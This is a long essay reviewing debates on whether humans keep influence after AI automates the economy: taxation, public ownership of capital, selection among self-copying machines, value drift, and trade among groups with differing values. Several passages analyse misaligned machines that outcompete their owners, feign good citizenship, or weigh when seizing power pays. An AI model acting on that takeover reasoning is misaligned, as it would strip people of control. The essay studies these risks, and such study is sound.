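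Albrecht's objection is a good reason for caution while most people still live on wages. It weakens as wages disappear, although Trammell and Patel accept that taxing capital would then slow growth more than it does today. If the aim is to correct drift, a tax doesn't fail when the taxed owners save less, because their share then grows more slowly. That objection concerns a different aim, which is how well workers live.

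Some economists would rather tax consumption than capital. Zvi reports Tom Holden's argument that people care about inequality in what others consume, and that taking capital reduces investment. In a note added to their essay in January 2026, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving in a simple model of an automated economy. But they say capital would still end up concentrated in a few hands.

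A consumption tax would collect almost nothing from machines that spend very little. In the 99-to-1 example, humans spend 1.98 units a year and machines 0.005, so humans would pay more than 99.7% of the tax. It would mostly move money between humans. Zvi goes further and argues that, since AIs don't consume in the usual sense, the tax would speed up the loss of human influence.

Trammell and Patel's other suggestions also fit machines less well than people. They favour taxing large inheritances, but a machine that never dies leaves no inheritance. Taxes on land and other natural resources would be hard to avoid, but they can't raise more than those resources earn. Requiring every large owner to spend at least 2% a year would close the gap in the example without a tax. Zvi objects that nobody knows what would count as spending for a machine, and that such a rule might waste enormous resources.

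The chance of people getting any of these policies depends partly on whether elections still matter. Alexander thinks it fairly likely that voters would eventually tax large fortunes enough to make them grow more slowly than the economy. He suggests that voters may tolerate great wealth while it seems necessary for growth, but be less generous to immortal owners who do no work.

### Who should own the machines?

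People would depend less on each year's taxes if they already owned the capital. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the main proposals by how much control they give people.

| Proposal | What people get | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | Private owners, under laws that voters can influence |
| Universal basic services | Free necessities, such as food and housing | Private owners or the state |
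| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from capital that the state owns | The state, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Each person, as a shareholder |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Equipment they can direct, shut down or destroy | Each person, directly |

Alaska already has a fund that pays residents dividends, and Norway uses its fund to pay for public services. A state that owns shares in a company can keep collecting dividends after the company moves abroad, even though it may no longer get any tax from the company.

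Such a fund could also help correct drift. In the earlier model of saving, the human share stays above 90% if the owners of a tenth of human wealth spend as little as the machines do. A public fund could hold that tenth for everyone and spend as little. But a fund worth a tenth of today's wealth would come to only about €16,000 a person, and a payout of 0.5% would be about €80 a year. At a 5% return, the payments would take over 150 years to grow a thousandfold, to €80,000, and at a 30% return they would take about 23 years. Voters with no wages would have every reason to demand higher payouts now, even if that left their descendants with a smaller share. A single fund would also be an obvious prize for anyone who captured the state.

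Universal basic capital avoids that danger by giving people their own shares, but people could sell those shares to pay for something else. Trammell and Ho note that governments might restrict such sales, much as Americans can't borrow against their social security. A reader of *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* saw Trump Accounts, which give American newborns $1,000 to invest, as a small step in this direction. That is about 0.5% of an equal share of the world's wealth.

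A government could instead give people cash and let them buy shares. Trammell and Ho offer three reasons why it might not. People used to living on wages may save too little. Widespread ownership may protect everybody, including people who wouldn't have bought shares, from a few powerful owners. And a large fund may be able to invest more cheaply than small savers, or in private companies they can't reach. But Trammell and Ho also point out that rich countries already support elderly and disabled people whose work brings in little, so people may be able to rely on lasting transfers without owning the machines.

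Companies could also agree in advance to share exceptional profits. Alexander describes how OpenAI once capped its investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to a nonprofit. If an investment had grown 10,000-fold, the nonprofit would have received 99% of its value. A cap like this costs investors nothing unless the company does extraordinarily well, but it protects the public only if the company can't remove it later. OpenAI had already announced plans to change the arrangement when Alexander was writing.

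The most extreme idea on Trammell and Ho's list is kill switches, which they admit may sound cartoonish. People who can no longer strike could shut down some of the machines instead. The threat would be weak if others could quickly replace those machines. An economy whose capital doubled every year could rebuild 1% of it in about five days, while one whose capital grew by 3% a year would need about four months. A switch would therefore give its owner much more power if it controlled something slow to replace, such as a power station, but the owner could also do much more harm with it.

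## Would competition among machines replace human values?

People could own every machine in the world and still lose influence if the machines gradually stopped doing what their owners wanted. Nobody would have to plan this. If machines have different goals, and some goals lead machines to multiply faster, machines with those goals will eventually have most of the influence, whoever had it at first. Unaligned machines face this risk as much as humans do, because their original goals could also disappear.

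### How selection would work

Selection requires only that machines differ in ways that affect how fast they multiply, and that copies inherit these differences. Suppose every machine starts out serving its owner, but one copy in a million comes out faulty and cares only about making more copies. The faulty machines spend nothing on anybody's comfort, so they multiply 5% faster per generation than the others. Let R be the ratio of faulty machines to sound ones, and u the chance that a copy is faulty. Then, roughly:

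R(t+1) = 1.05R(t) + u

If u is one in a million, half of all machines are faulty after 222 generations. Without the 5% advantage, about 0.02% would be faulty by then. If machines replaced themselves every month, 222 generations would take less than 19 years.

Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one scenario, people copy their minds into computers and hand over one mental task after another to specialised software, until nothing conscious is left. In another, minds that only work outcompete minds that make time for art, games and friendship. These activities may have helped our ancestors survive or find mates, but they might be useless in a later economy. Bostrom thought people could reliably prevent these outcomes only by taking control of evolution, which would require a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the highest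 level.

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) applies similar reasoning to competition in general. The AI researcher Beren Millidge summarised it in a talk at a San Diego workshop in December 2025. In his summary, machines might multiply until they had barely enough resources to keep going, a condition he calls Malthusian. Any value that didn't help a machine gather resources or reproduce would then be a handicap. Machines would lose whatever values people had given them and all end up pursuing power and reproduction.

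In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, who also argues for machine property rights, defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He lists three things that might prevent it: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a strong advantage for defence over attack.

### Why goals might not matter

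Christiano replies in *Why might the future be good?* that unselfish agents can gather resources too. An agent that wants to make people happy would lose to a rival that wants only copies of itself if it spent everything on happiness today. So it gathers resources just as eagerly, or joins with others to stop the rival from expanding, and makes people happy later. As long as both agents behave the same way, neither goal has an advantage.

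In the example of the faulty machines, the sound ones could keep up by spending nothing on their owners until the competition ended. But if it never ended, the owners would wait forever, and their values would have influence only in theory. Christiano's reply therefore works only if the competition eventually ends or the sound machines' spending stays small relative to their growing wealth.

It also assumes that agents pass on their values exactly, that agents with different goals are equally competent, and that complicated values take no more resources to hold than simple ones.

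### Small errors and weak inspections

Large improvements in copying accuracy would delay the spread of faulty machines relatively little, because faulty machines multiply exponentially once they exist. If only one copy in a trillion were faulty, the faulty machines would still reach half of the total after about 505 generations. Making copies a million times more accurate would only slightly more than double the time.

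That calculation assumes trillions of machines, so that some faulty copies appear in every generation. In a population of a billion, the first faulty copy would typically take a thousand generations to appear. If only one copy in 10^24 were faulty, it would take about a million billion generations. Very accurate copying can therefore protect values for a long time if it prevents the first fault, but it does little to slow a fault's spread once it has appeared.

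Owners could also look for faulty machines and remove them. If they caught 6% each generation, the ratio of faulty to sound machines would change by a factor of 1.05 × 0.94, or 0.987, per generation, and faulty machines would never exceed one in 10,000. If they caught only 4%, faulty machines would make up half the total after about 1,100 generations. As in Mohseni's model of alignment, the outcome depends on whether the penalty is larger than the advantage.

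Machines can also change because people modify them. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, co-written by Westover and Khandelwal, argues that AI systems become more likely to be misaligned the more often people modify them. The post compares this drift to a very small reward for misalignment during training. Training tends to find the flaws in any fixed method of scoring an AI's behaviour, and drift might do the same. The analogy doesn't show how fast drift would be, but it gives a reason to expect errors to accumulate in a harmful direction instead of cancelling out.

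### Would careful people fall behind?

A reader of Christiano's essay asked whether machines with stable long-range goals could survive competition with machines that lacked them. Christiano thought a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. The reader answered that the stable machines people could build in time might be too inefficient to survive. Many AI researchers seemed to prefer what the reader called "heuristic soup", a mixture of rules of thumb without a clear overall goal.

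In another early online exchange, someone argued that careful people would fall behind even if they eventually learned to control their machines. Methods of control depend on how a machine works, so people can't do much of the research before the machine exists. Each time a new kind of AI appeared, careful people would have to stop and work out how to control it. Meanwhile, people who planned less far ahead, or who thought their values were simple and easy to pass on, would already be using it. Careful people might keep everything they owned on Earth, but most new wealth would go to uncontrolled machines or machines with simple values. On this view, only a singleton could keep careful people from falling behind.

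The more times this happened, the more influence people would lose. Suppose careful people start with 99% of all influence, and each new kind of AI reduces their resources by 10% relative to everyone else's. They would still have about 97% after ten new kinds of AI, but only about half after 44. They would lose much less if methods of controlling one kind of machine also worked on the next.

The claim that only a singleton could help also seems too strong. If careful people held 99% of influence and could cooperate, they might forbid others to use new machines until people knew how to control them. That would require strong coordination, one of Assadi's three ways out, but not necessarily a world government.

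### What do complicated values cost?

An agent that postponed all its pleasures might still be at some disadvantage to a machine that wanted only copies of itself, because the agent's more complicated values would give it more to check. Before acting, the agent would have to check whether a plan might damage any of the things it cared about, and it would have to make sure that its successors cared about all of them too.

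The long-run effect depends on whether the cost grows with the economy. If checking always makes an agent's wealth grow 1 percentage point a year more slowly than its rivals', a lead of 99 to 1 disappears in about 460 years. But some of the work might need doing only once for the whole society. If a society spends 1 unit a year to preserve and study its values, that is 1% of a total of 100 units, but only 0.001% of a total of 100,000. Large, rich societies could then afford complicated values more easily than small societies could.

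People might reduce the disadvantage further by keeping their values out of the competition. They could live somewhere safe and take as long as they liked to decide what they wanted, while their machines gathered resources elsewhere. The machines would only need to protect them and eventually follow their instructions. But people would have to care whether competition changes their values, and many may not.

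### Has any generation controlled the future?

Robin Hanson accepts that values will change, but he thinks they have always changed and that machines are not a special case. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz describes him as seeing fears about AI as part of a broader fear of changing values and of the future in general.

Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, discussed this view in a series of short online posts. He quotes Hanson, who argues that human culture can already express a very wide range of values and that genetic engineering would widen it further. Artificial minds could in principle want anything, but Hanson expects early ones to take over roles that humans once had, or similar ones, and so to have only some of the possible values. He accepts that AI may make values change faster, but suggests that altruists should discount the future by how much the world changes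 rather than by how many years pass. Someone who accepts the changes of the next thousand years would then have less reason to object if the same changes took ten years.

Garfinkel agrees that no generation can really choose the future while competition or random drift remains strong. Over the past ten thousand years, farming replaced hunting and gathering, states grew, slavery became common, and divisions between classes and sexes became stricter, all without anyone deciding that these things should happen. A few groups, such as the early Christians, did have a lasting influence, but he treats them as exceptions.

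He finds it unclear what people mean when they worry that humanity will lose control of its future. They might mean that even the most powerful people will have little say over their own lives. In the film *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in a simulated world, people may have at least as much influence over the distant future as hunter-gatherers did, but they have much less control over how they live. They might also mean that future people will be unusually unhappy with their world, or that humanity will miss a rare chance to coordinate and choose its future deliberately. All of these could happen even if machines did roughly what their users wanted.

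### When technology changes first

Garfinkel doubts that drifting values have caused most social change. Farming changed how people lived, and much of the change in their values came afterwards. They didn't take up farming because they had become fonder of inequality or more willing to risk disease. He guesses that without technological and economic change, an average society in 10,000 BC and one in AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much as they did. Nobody can check this guess directly, because it concerns a history that never happened.

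Someone replied that vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in China for centuries, although southern China has a similar climate and crops. Garfinkel accepted that cultural differences can last, as Christianity in most of Europe and Islam in most of the Middle East have for over a thousand years. But he thinks technology matters more over long periods, because it affects which kinds of society survive. If selection became much weaker, random drift might matter relatively more.

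Copying a society's values exactly might not be enough for machines to preserve it. A society might go on valuing equality for thousands of years and still lose most of its influence if some invention made unequal societies more productive. Christiano's patient agents could adopt the invention and delay equality, but people living in that society might not consider this much of a success.

### Should we worry about our descendants too?

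The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's complaint as follows in an essay on "otherness" and AI. People fear future machines more than future humans because they think machines are more likely to kill people, seize property and overthrow governments, and because they expect machines' values to lead to a worthless future. Hanson thinks machines are no worse than future humans in either respect, so he attributes the extra fear to prejudice against outsiders.

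Carlsmith thinks the comparison is hasty. A machine trained to fit into a human economy might not share human goals. Laws and social pressure might also stop protecting humans once machines held most of the power to use force.

Carlsmith takes the other half of the comparison, about future humans, more seriously. Hanson argues that human values have changed mainly through competition, chance and economic change, with little help from moral reasoning, and that they will keep changing even without AI. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by modern values if they thought about them carefully. But if Hanson is right, and our descendants would create a world that we would find worthless even after careful thought, then someone who cared about the future would have a reason to worry about future humans too. It wouldn't follow that they should worry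 less about machines.

Hanson might ask whether we are glad the Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone is glad to have been created with their own values instead of somebody else's. Even creatures that wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad we hadn't prevented them. A better test is whether the Greeks, after thinking it through, would be glad they hadn't controlled our values. If we could convince Aristotle that slavery was wrong, he would see that preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But this answer is little use to Hanson, because he denies that reasoning caused most of the change in values.

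Carlsmith still feels uncomfortable about trying to control what future people value. He doesn't think anyone has to lock in today's moral opinions, since people could leave room for changes they would approve of after reflection. He also denies that influencing future values is always brainwashing. If someone diverts a rolling boulder from a button that would create Sally, who cares only about paperclips, to one that will create Bill, who follows moral rules, they haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed.

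A reader of Carlsmith's essay thought it had missed another of Hanson's arguments, that machines may not form a single side against humans. Clever people could probably defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a group. Future conflicts might likewise have humans and machines on both sides. Another reader answered that such mixed sides were more plausible if many machines were reliably aligned. If they weren't, humans could fare much the same whether or not the machines united.

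### Why children might be different from machines

Garfinkel disagrees with Hanson about how much values can change. He thinks human biology strongly favours certain values, and that machines need not have the same biases.

A simple model shows how much human nature could limit the drift of values. Suppose each generation's values move one step in a random direction. Their typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of generations, reaching 10 steps after 100 generations and 100 steps after 10,000. Now suppose human nature also pulls each generation back, so that it keeps 90% of the previous generation's distance before taking its own random step. The typical distance then never exceeds about 2.3 steps.

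The same pull that, in Christiano's view, stops any one group's influence from lasting also keeps the values of humanity as a whole from drifting very far. Machines would not have this pull unless their builders gave it to them, and even then an update could remove it.

Christiano has a moral reason to care about this difference. He accepts that all his values depend on accidents, but he is more comfortable with those that come from human biology than with those that come from his childhood, and least comfortable with those that depend on his current blood sugar. Future humans would share that biology, while machines might share none of it. He also feels inclined to support other people's values in return for their supporting his. People today benefit from earlier generations' willingness to let values change, so they may owe their children the same tolerance. It is less clear that they need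 to extend it to whatever values machines happen to have.

The two kinds of change also affect the human share differently. It falls if machines stop serving what any human wants, but not if our great-grandchildren want things we would hate.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people may be too pessimistic about machine successors because they often picture a machine that wants only paperclips or has random, alien preferences. This claim rests partly on an informal Twitter poll, which is weak evidence even about what people imagine. A machine trained on human culture might want something more familiar.

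Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much less hopeful in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of their main arguments, as Hanson (2025) paraphrases it in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, is that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in different circumstances. If so, a machine could behave like a good citizen while it worked among humans and want something quite different after humans stopped mattering to the economy.

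### Could competition produce values like ours?

Millidge's talk challenges a different part of the selection argument. Humans are products of fierce competition, and they ended up caring about love, justice and play. This counts against Alexander's version, which predicts that fierce competition will destroy everything except the drive to spread.

Millidge begins with the example of plankton, which compete intensely in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet no super-plankton has replaced all the others. Extra ability in any one area brings diminishing returns, and energy spent on one ability isn't available for another, so organisms specialise. Each new species also creates opportunities for others. When a species becomes very common, its rivals and predators evolve ways to exploit it, which reduces its advantage through what biologists call *frequency-dependent selection*.

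Suppose a new kind of machine grows 20% faster than its rivals when it is rare, but loses 4 percentage points of that advantage for every 10% of the population it gains. It levels off at half the population, because its advantage is gone by then and it would do worse than its rivals if it grew further. This effect preserves a variety of machines, but it would protect humans only if they did something better than machines when humans were rare. If human businesses grew at 3% a year however few were left, while machines grew at 5%, the human share would shrink towards zero.

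Millidge's more important argument is that competition rewards kindness and loyalty within groups, because a group that works together can defeat people who fight alone. Anger makes people willing to punish cheats, and envy discourages anyone from becoming too powerful. Curiosity and play help people discover new ways to live. Cultures turned these drives into ideas they could teach, such as duty, honour and justice, and later into political systems such as liberalism. Animals have evolved cooperation many times, so Millidge thinks machines might also develop it, along with values that humans would recognise. People have written so much about human values that today's language models already understand many of them.

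Alexander's essay is more hopeful about *slack*, meaning spare resources that let agents do things that don't help them compete. Millidge thinks slack mostly lets values change at random, and that most random changes are for the worse.

His argument depends on several conditions, and he points out ways in which machines might fail to meet them.

| Condition | Why it matters | How machines might differ |
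|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A group can restrain any one member | One machine might become stronger than all the rest together |
| Gains from trade | Both sides benefit from cooperating | Machines with single, conflicting goals may have little to trade |
| Some risk of cheating | People develop norms such as honesty to prevent it | Machines that can read each other's minds may not need such norms |
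| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | Machines may remember much better than humans |
| Good communication | Partners can negotiate | Machines may communicate much faster |
| Limited computing power | It is easier to follow a rule against stealing than to judge every case | Machines may be able to calculate exactly when stealing pays |

Repeated dealings also don't guarantee cooperation. Millidge says that cooperation becomes the best strategy when agents expect to meet many times. That is true with partners who reciprocate, but cheating is still the best strategy against agents who always cheat. Memory and reputation make cooperation possible, but whether it starts may depend on history or luck.

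### Who gets to cooperate?

Even a very cooperative society of machines might exclude humans. Suppose the strongest machine has 30% of all power, ten weaker ones have 6.5% each, and humans have the other 5%. The ten weaker machines can restrain the strongest by working together, because it is not "more powerful than everybody", as Millidge puts it. But they have 65% without the humans, so they don't need to offer humans anything. Humans would have a strong bargaining position only if the machines were split into closely matched sides, say 48% to 47%.

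Some readers of the talk made similar objections. One pointed out that a world of corporations could have contracts, reputations and alliances, and still contain nothing worth caring about. Another noted that humans have cooperated mainly with others of similar power, and that humans' treatment of other species is not encouraging.

A third critic distinguished caring about a friend from cooperating because it is useful. People easily drop a habit that has stopped being useful, as they might switch to a better appointment calendar. A machine that cooperated out of habit or calculation would betray its partners once it benefited from doing so, unlike one that cared about its friends for their own sake. But competition might never produce a machine that cared, because a clever enough machine could work out when to act friendly without feeling any affection.

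Millidge largely agreed with the last critic. He thinks competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but he doesn't claim it always will. Machines might commonly cooperate with each other without including humans or holding values we would consider good.

### Minds that merge

Machines might not stay separate long enough for competition to replace human values. Millidge thinks empires stopped growing mainly because rulers had to depend on other people. A pharaoh who sent a general to conquer a province might lose his throne to the general. A machine could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. If it also let other machines merge with it, very large minds might form and eventually become a singleton. Millidge expects a singleton to become more likely over time, because once one formed, it would probably last.

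A mind that grew by persuading others to join would have to offer them something. Millidge hopes this would favour broadly appealing values, much as liberalism let people with different beliefs work together. One reader suggested that the merged mind could combine its members' goals according to their bargaining power. If a mind that wanted paperclips had 99% of the bargaining power and one that wanted staples had 1%, the merged mind would weight the two goals accordingly. Both might prefer this to continued competition. The same arrangement could preserve a large share of influence for human values if humans still had most of the bargaining power when the minds merged.

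Selection could start again inside a merged mind if some of its parts began reproducing for their own benefit, which Millidge compares to cancer. Distance would make this harder to prevent, because even at the speed of light a signal takes several minutes to cross a structure built around a star, and more than four years to reach the nearest other star. A distant colony would have to act on its own, so a mind might choose not to send out successors if it couldn't trust them to keep its values.

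Millidge admits he doesn't have good answers about what people should do. He suggests aligning as many machines as possible, since an aligned majority would have good reason to unite against the rest. The machines need not all have the same values, as long as the values they share are good for humans. He also hopes people will connect their brains directly to computers, so that they can communicate with machines quickly enough to take part in their society. People who did this might have more to offer as partners, but they would also face much of the same competitive pressure that machines face to change their values.

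## Would a stable human share make the future good?

If human owners stay patient, machines respect their property, and competition doesn't wear away anyone's values, humans might still have 99% of all influence in a million years. Even then, the future could be wonderful, mediocre or terrible, depending on how much good a share of resources can do and what people do with theirs.

### What is a share worth?

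Some people think that twice as many happy lives are twice as good. Their values are *proportional* to resources, as long as each happy life takes about the same amount to support. Other people mainly want everyone to have a safe and comfortable life. Their values *level off*, because beyond some point extra resources hardly help.

A simple formula for values that level off is:

V(x) = x(1 + h)/(x + h)

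Here x is the share of all resources that serves someone's values, and V is what that share achieves as a fraction of what all resources together could achieve. When x equals h, V is slightly more than half, so value levels off sooner when h is smaller.

| Share of resources | Proportional values | Values that level off late (h = 10%) | Values that level off early (h = 0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 99% |
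| 50% | 50% | 92% | 99.99% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |

The two kinds of values differ even more when we consider settling space. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) estimates that our civilisation could affect about 20 billion galaxies. By proportional standards, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. A pleasant civilisation that never left the solar system would achieve even less, although many people would call it a utopia.

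Proportional values also imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of that pleasant civilisation. This strange result is one reason to think that value levels off.

But levelling off makes a small share enough only if the limit applies to the difference humanity makes and people subtract the bad from the good before applying it. If the limit applies instead to the value of the whole universe, including any aliens, humanity's contribution is such a small part of the total that the curve is almost straight over that range, and the values are proportional in practice. If good and bad things have separate limits, one star system's worth of misery could cancel more than half the value of a civilisation spread across 10²² stars, as MacAskill points out.

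### What would people do with their share?

Christiano guessed that, judged by roughly proportional values, humanity's mixed long-term preferences might produce a future 10 times worse than his own values would, but probably not 1,000 times worse. He expected those preferences to resemble the moral views people express, and not to end up too far apart after reflection. His guess assumed that people would bargain successfully, and it drew mostly on academics and intellectuals, who he admitted might not be typical.

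If the factor is 10 and machines' resources produce nothing Christiano values, a 99% human share achieves just under 10% of what his own values could achieve with all resources. A 50% share achieves 5%, and a 1% share achieves 0.1%. If the factor is 1,000, even a 99% share achieves about 0.1%. By his standards, humans with decent preferences and 1% of resources would do as much good as humans with much worse preferences and 99%.

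Christiano also thought that altruists would produce most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of resources. Self-interested people might make a good world for themselves, but they would have little reason to create many more people or to make sure those people were happy. They might instead spend nearly everything on machines that experience nothing.

Altruists with 1% of resources would do more good than everyone else combined only if each unit they spent did more than 99 times as much good as a unit spent by others. At exactly 99 times, the whole world would achieve only 2% of the good that altruists could have achieved with all the resources, and at higher ratios it would achieve less. So altruists could do most of the good in a future that still missed nearly all of its potential.

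### Would people come to agree?

This waste would disappear if most people eventually worked out what makes a future good and then tried to bring it about. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the same series, Moorhouse and MacAskill explain why they don't expect this.

People today agree on a lot, but often on things that help with almost any goal, such as health and wealth. Better technology will let them pursue their final goals much more precisely. Someone who wants everyone to feel as much bliss as possible may then build a very different world from someone who wants people to get what they prefer. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after 10 metres, but may be far apart after 100 miles.

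Pressure to conform also makes people seem more alike than they would be if left alone. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Much of today's agreement may have similar causes, which might not last.

Machines could help people reason better and correct their factual mistakes. But people may choose machines that share their outlook, as politicians do with advisers. People may also ignore good advice. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone buying a birthday present for their partner who suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would no longer give their partner's interests special weight. Most people in that position would probably still buy the present.

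Growing wealth might make people more generous, because they run out of useful things to buy for themselves. But so far billionaires give away little of what they could. They own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they donate about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return. Very rich people could also find new ways to spend money on themselves, such as owning galaxies as collector's items or creating a billion blissful copies of themselves.

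Agreement is also unlikely for a philosophical reason. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't care, or so demanding that people avoid learning them. If there are none, nothing obvious would lead people with different starting points to the same answer. Even two people who believe only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them with the fewest resources.

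The human share is a problematic measure of how good the future will be because it treats all human values as one category. That makes most sense if humans would agree with one another after reflection but machines wouldn't agree with them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this combination is less likely than people suppose. Human nature seems too vague to settle precise questions about what is good. If something about the world itself, such as what pleasure is like, could settle them, it might lead machines to the same answers.

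For someone with proportional values, a future run by other humans might be little better than one run by machines, or both might be good. For someone who mainly wants people to have safe, comfortable lives, the human share of influence is a better guide to how good the future would be, since most humans want that too.

### Trading instead of agreeing

People who disagree can each get most of what they want if they want different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin that bears Julius Caesar's portrait. He has a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because few other people want them as much.

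They apply the same idea to space. Suppose most people want a comfortable and fairly familiar utopia, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach. Both groups would get almost everything they wanted.

The minority might be able to do this even if it started with 1% of everything. It could offer its 1% of the Earth and the Milky Way, which the majority could use soon, in exchange for claims to distant galaxies that the majority hardly cared about. By proportional standards, the minority would go from 1% of what was possible to nearly 100%. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such trades could work even if as few as one person in a million had the right values, which is about 8,000 people today.

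This trade depends on the majority's values levelling off. Two groups with proportional values would both want the distant galaxies, but they could still gain from a *hybrid good*, something that serves both groups. For example, one group might want bliss and the other wisdom, with equal resources. If they use their resources separately, each achieves 50% of what it could with all the resources. If they build a society of people who are both blissful and wise, each might achieve 80%. But two groups that worship different gods may find no hybrid, so each stays at 50%. Each might find it easier to trade with an environmentalist than with the other group.

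The altruists would also have to compete with people who want galaxies for selfish reasons. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with proportional values as in the population overall. If 1% of people were altruists and everyone was equally rich, altruists would make up about a tenth of those competing for distant galaxies. They might then get about a tenth of those galaxies, which is still ten times their share of the population.

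MacAskill once thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was below 1% of what it could be. The arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and he later settled on 5–10%. This is close to Christiano's guess of a tenth, but Christiano was comparing the future with one shaped by his own values.

### How threats could undo the gains

People could threaten to make the world worse instead of offering something useful. Someone who doesn't care about animals might threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless an animal lover pays. The animal lover has to choose between losing money and letting the animals suffer, and would be better off if the person making the threat had never existed. Christiano worried about threats too, because humans can't protect their share by copying the threats.

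The damage depends on how many threats people carry out and on how bad suffering is compared with how good happiness is. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats and the other 99% on the best possible uses. If a unit of resources spent on the worst things does w times as much harm as a unit spent on the best things does good, the value of the future is 99 − w, where 100 is the best possible.

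| Weight of bad things (w) | Value of the future |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98 |
| 4 | 95 |
| 10 | 89 |
| 100 | −1 |

In unpublished work, MacAskill estimates a weight between 4 and 10. If the weight were 100, a future in which people spend 99% of resources perfectly would be worse than no future.

Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people without such scruples. Laws against blackmail and extortion help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that it would be easy to extend them to every harmful threat. For example, it is legal to ask someone for money because you will be sad without it, even if your sadness would upset them. There is little public research on such threats, partly because people worry that writing about them could make them more common.

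Trade could also fail because too few people hold power. If 1,000 people chosen at random had all human influence, there would be only about a 0.1% chance that any of them held a view shared by one person in a million. The human share of influence would be the same, but most rare values would have nobody to bargain for them.

Majorities might also ban what minorities value most, just as most rich countries ban psychedelic drugs. And people might start bargaining too late. While most people still want a more comfortable life, they may happily give up distant galaxies to get it. Once everyone is extremely rich, their remaining wants will be the ones that level off slowly as people get more, and many people may want the galaxies too.

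### What if nobody shares your values?

In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), Joe Carlsmith asks whether someone with no resources, and so nothing to trade, would be better off in a world with many powers than in a world with one. He starts from *value fragility*, the claim that if two agents' values differ even slightly, a future that one of them optimises intensely will be worth little to the other. He then considers a world in which many agents hold power but none has exactly your values.

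On a pessimistic view, the agents divide the universe and each fills its own part with whatever it wants. If one makes paperclips, another staples and another thumbtacks, the result is no better for you than a universe full of paperclips. If the agents instead agreed on a compromise and acted together, they would behave like a single powerful agent whose values still weren't yours.

Carlsmith observes that people often feel safer when many agents hold power, and asks why. Perhaps rivals prevent one another from pursuing their goals to extremes, where slight differences in values matter most. He has trouble thinking of a convincing example, because an agent with less power can still pursue its goals as hard as possible with the power it has.

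In a reply to Carlsmith's post, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that agents who live among others have a reason to be helpful, because others reward helpfulness and punish its absence. Much of what people value is helpful in this way. A variety of viewpoints also makes it less likely that everyone will overlook something important. These are good reasons to prefer many powers to one, but the first gives agents a reason to help only those whose approval they need. The agents might help one another and ignore humans, like the cooperative machines that Millidge describes.

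Matthew Barnett replied with the example of an entirely selfish person. The rest of humanity has different values and is billions of times more powerful, but it doesn't kill him and take his belongings. Laws and moral norms leave him enough to live well, and Barnett hopes that misaligned machines would treat humans similarly. However, the selfish person already has a small share of influence, because he owns things and the law protects him. Carlsmith was asking about someone whose values have no share at all. And a small share is enough for the selfish person only if he reaches a point where he wants little more.

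Carlsmith finds more hope in niceness, meaning caring to some extent about how things go by someone else's standards. If other agents spent 1% of all resources on what you wanted, you would do as well as if you owned that 1% yourself. You would get 99% of what was possible if your values levelled off early, as in the last column of the first table, but only 1% if they were proportional to resources.

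The same argument applies to a machine in a world run by humans. Suppose it has 1% of all resources and could try to seize the rest, but would be left with nothing if it failed. The attempt is worthwhile at any chance of success above 1% if the machine's values are proportional, but only above 99% if they level off early. If it needed 49 equal partners, it would get only 2% from success, so even with proportional values it would need a chance above 50%. Humans are therefore more likely to keep a 99% share if machines' values level off early, or if machines need many allies to take over. Carlsmith also suggests that humans could make credible commitments to share power, which would give machines less to gain from a takeover.

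### Would stable shares preserve present mistakes?

People can keep their influence, trade fairly and still be wrong about what matters. In 1750, many people with power accepted slavery. If shares of influence had stayed fixed from then on and everyone had passed on their values unchanged, slavery might have lasted indefinitely. MacAskill warns that a future society might make a similar mistake by keeping the values of the early 21st century, or by permanently settling on its values before anyone has thought hard about them.

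Some of today's victims can't speak up for themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that groups who suffered discrimination often won better treatment by protesting and striking. Chickens can't do this, and humans kill about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds might never complain either if their makers designed them to enjoy serving people, but their servitude might still be wrong.

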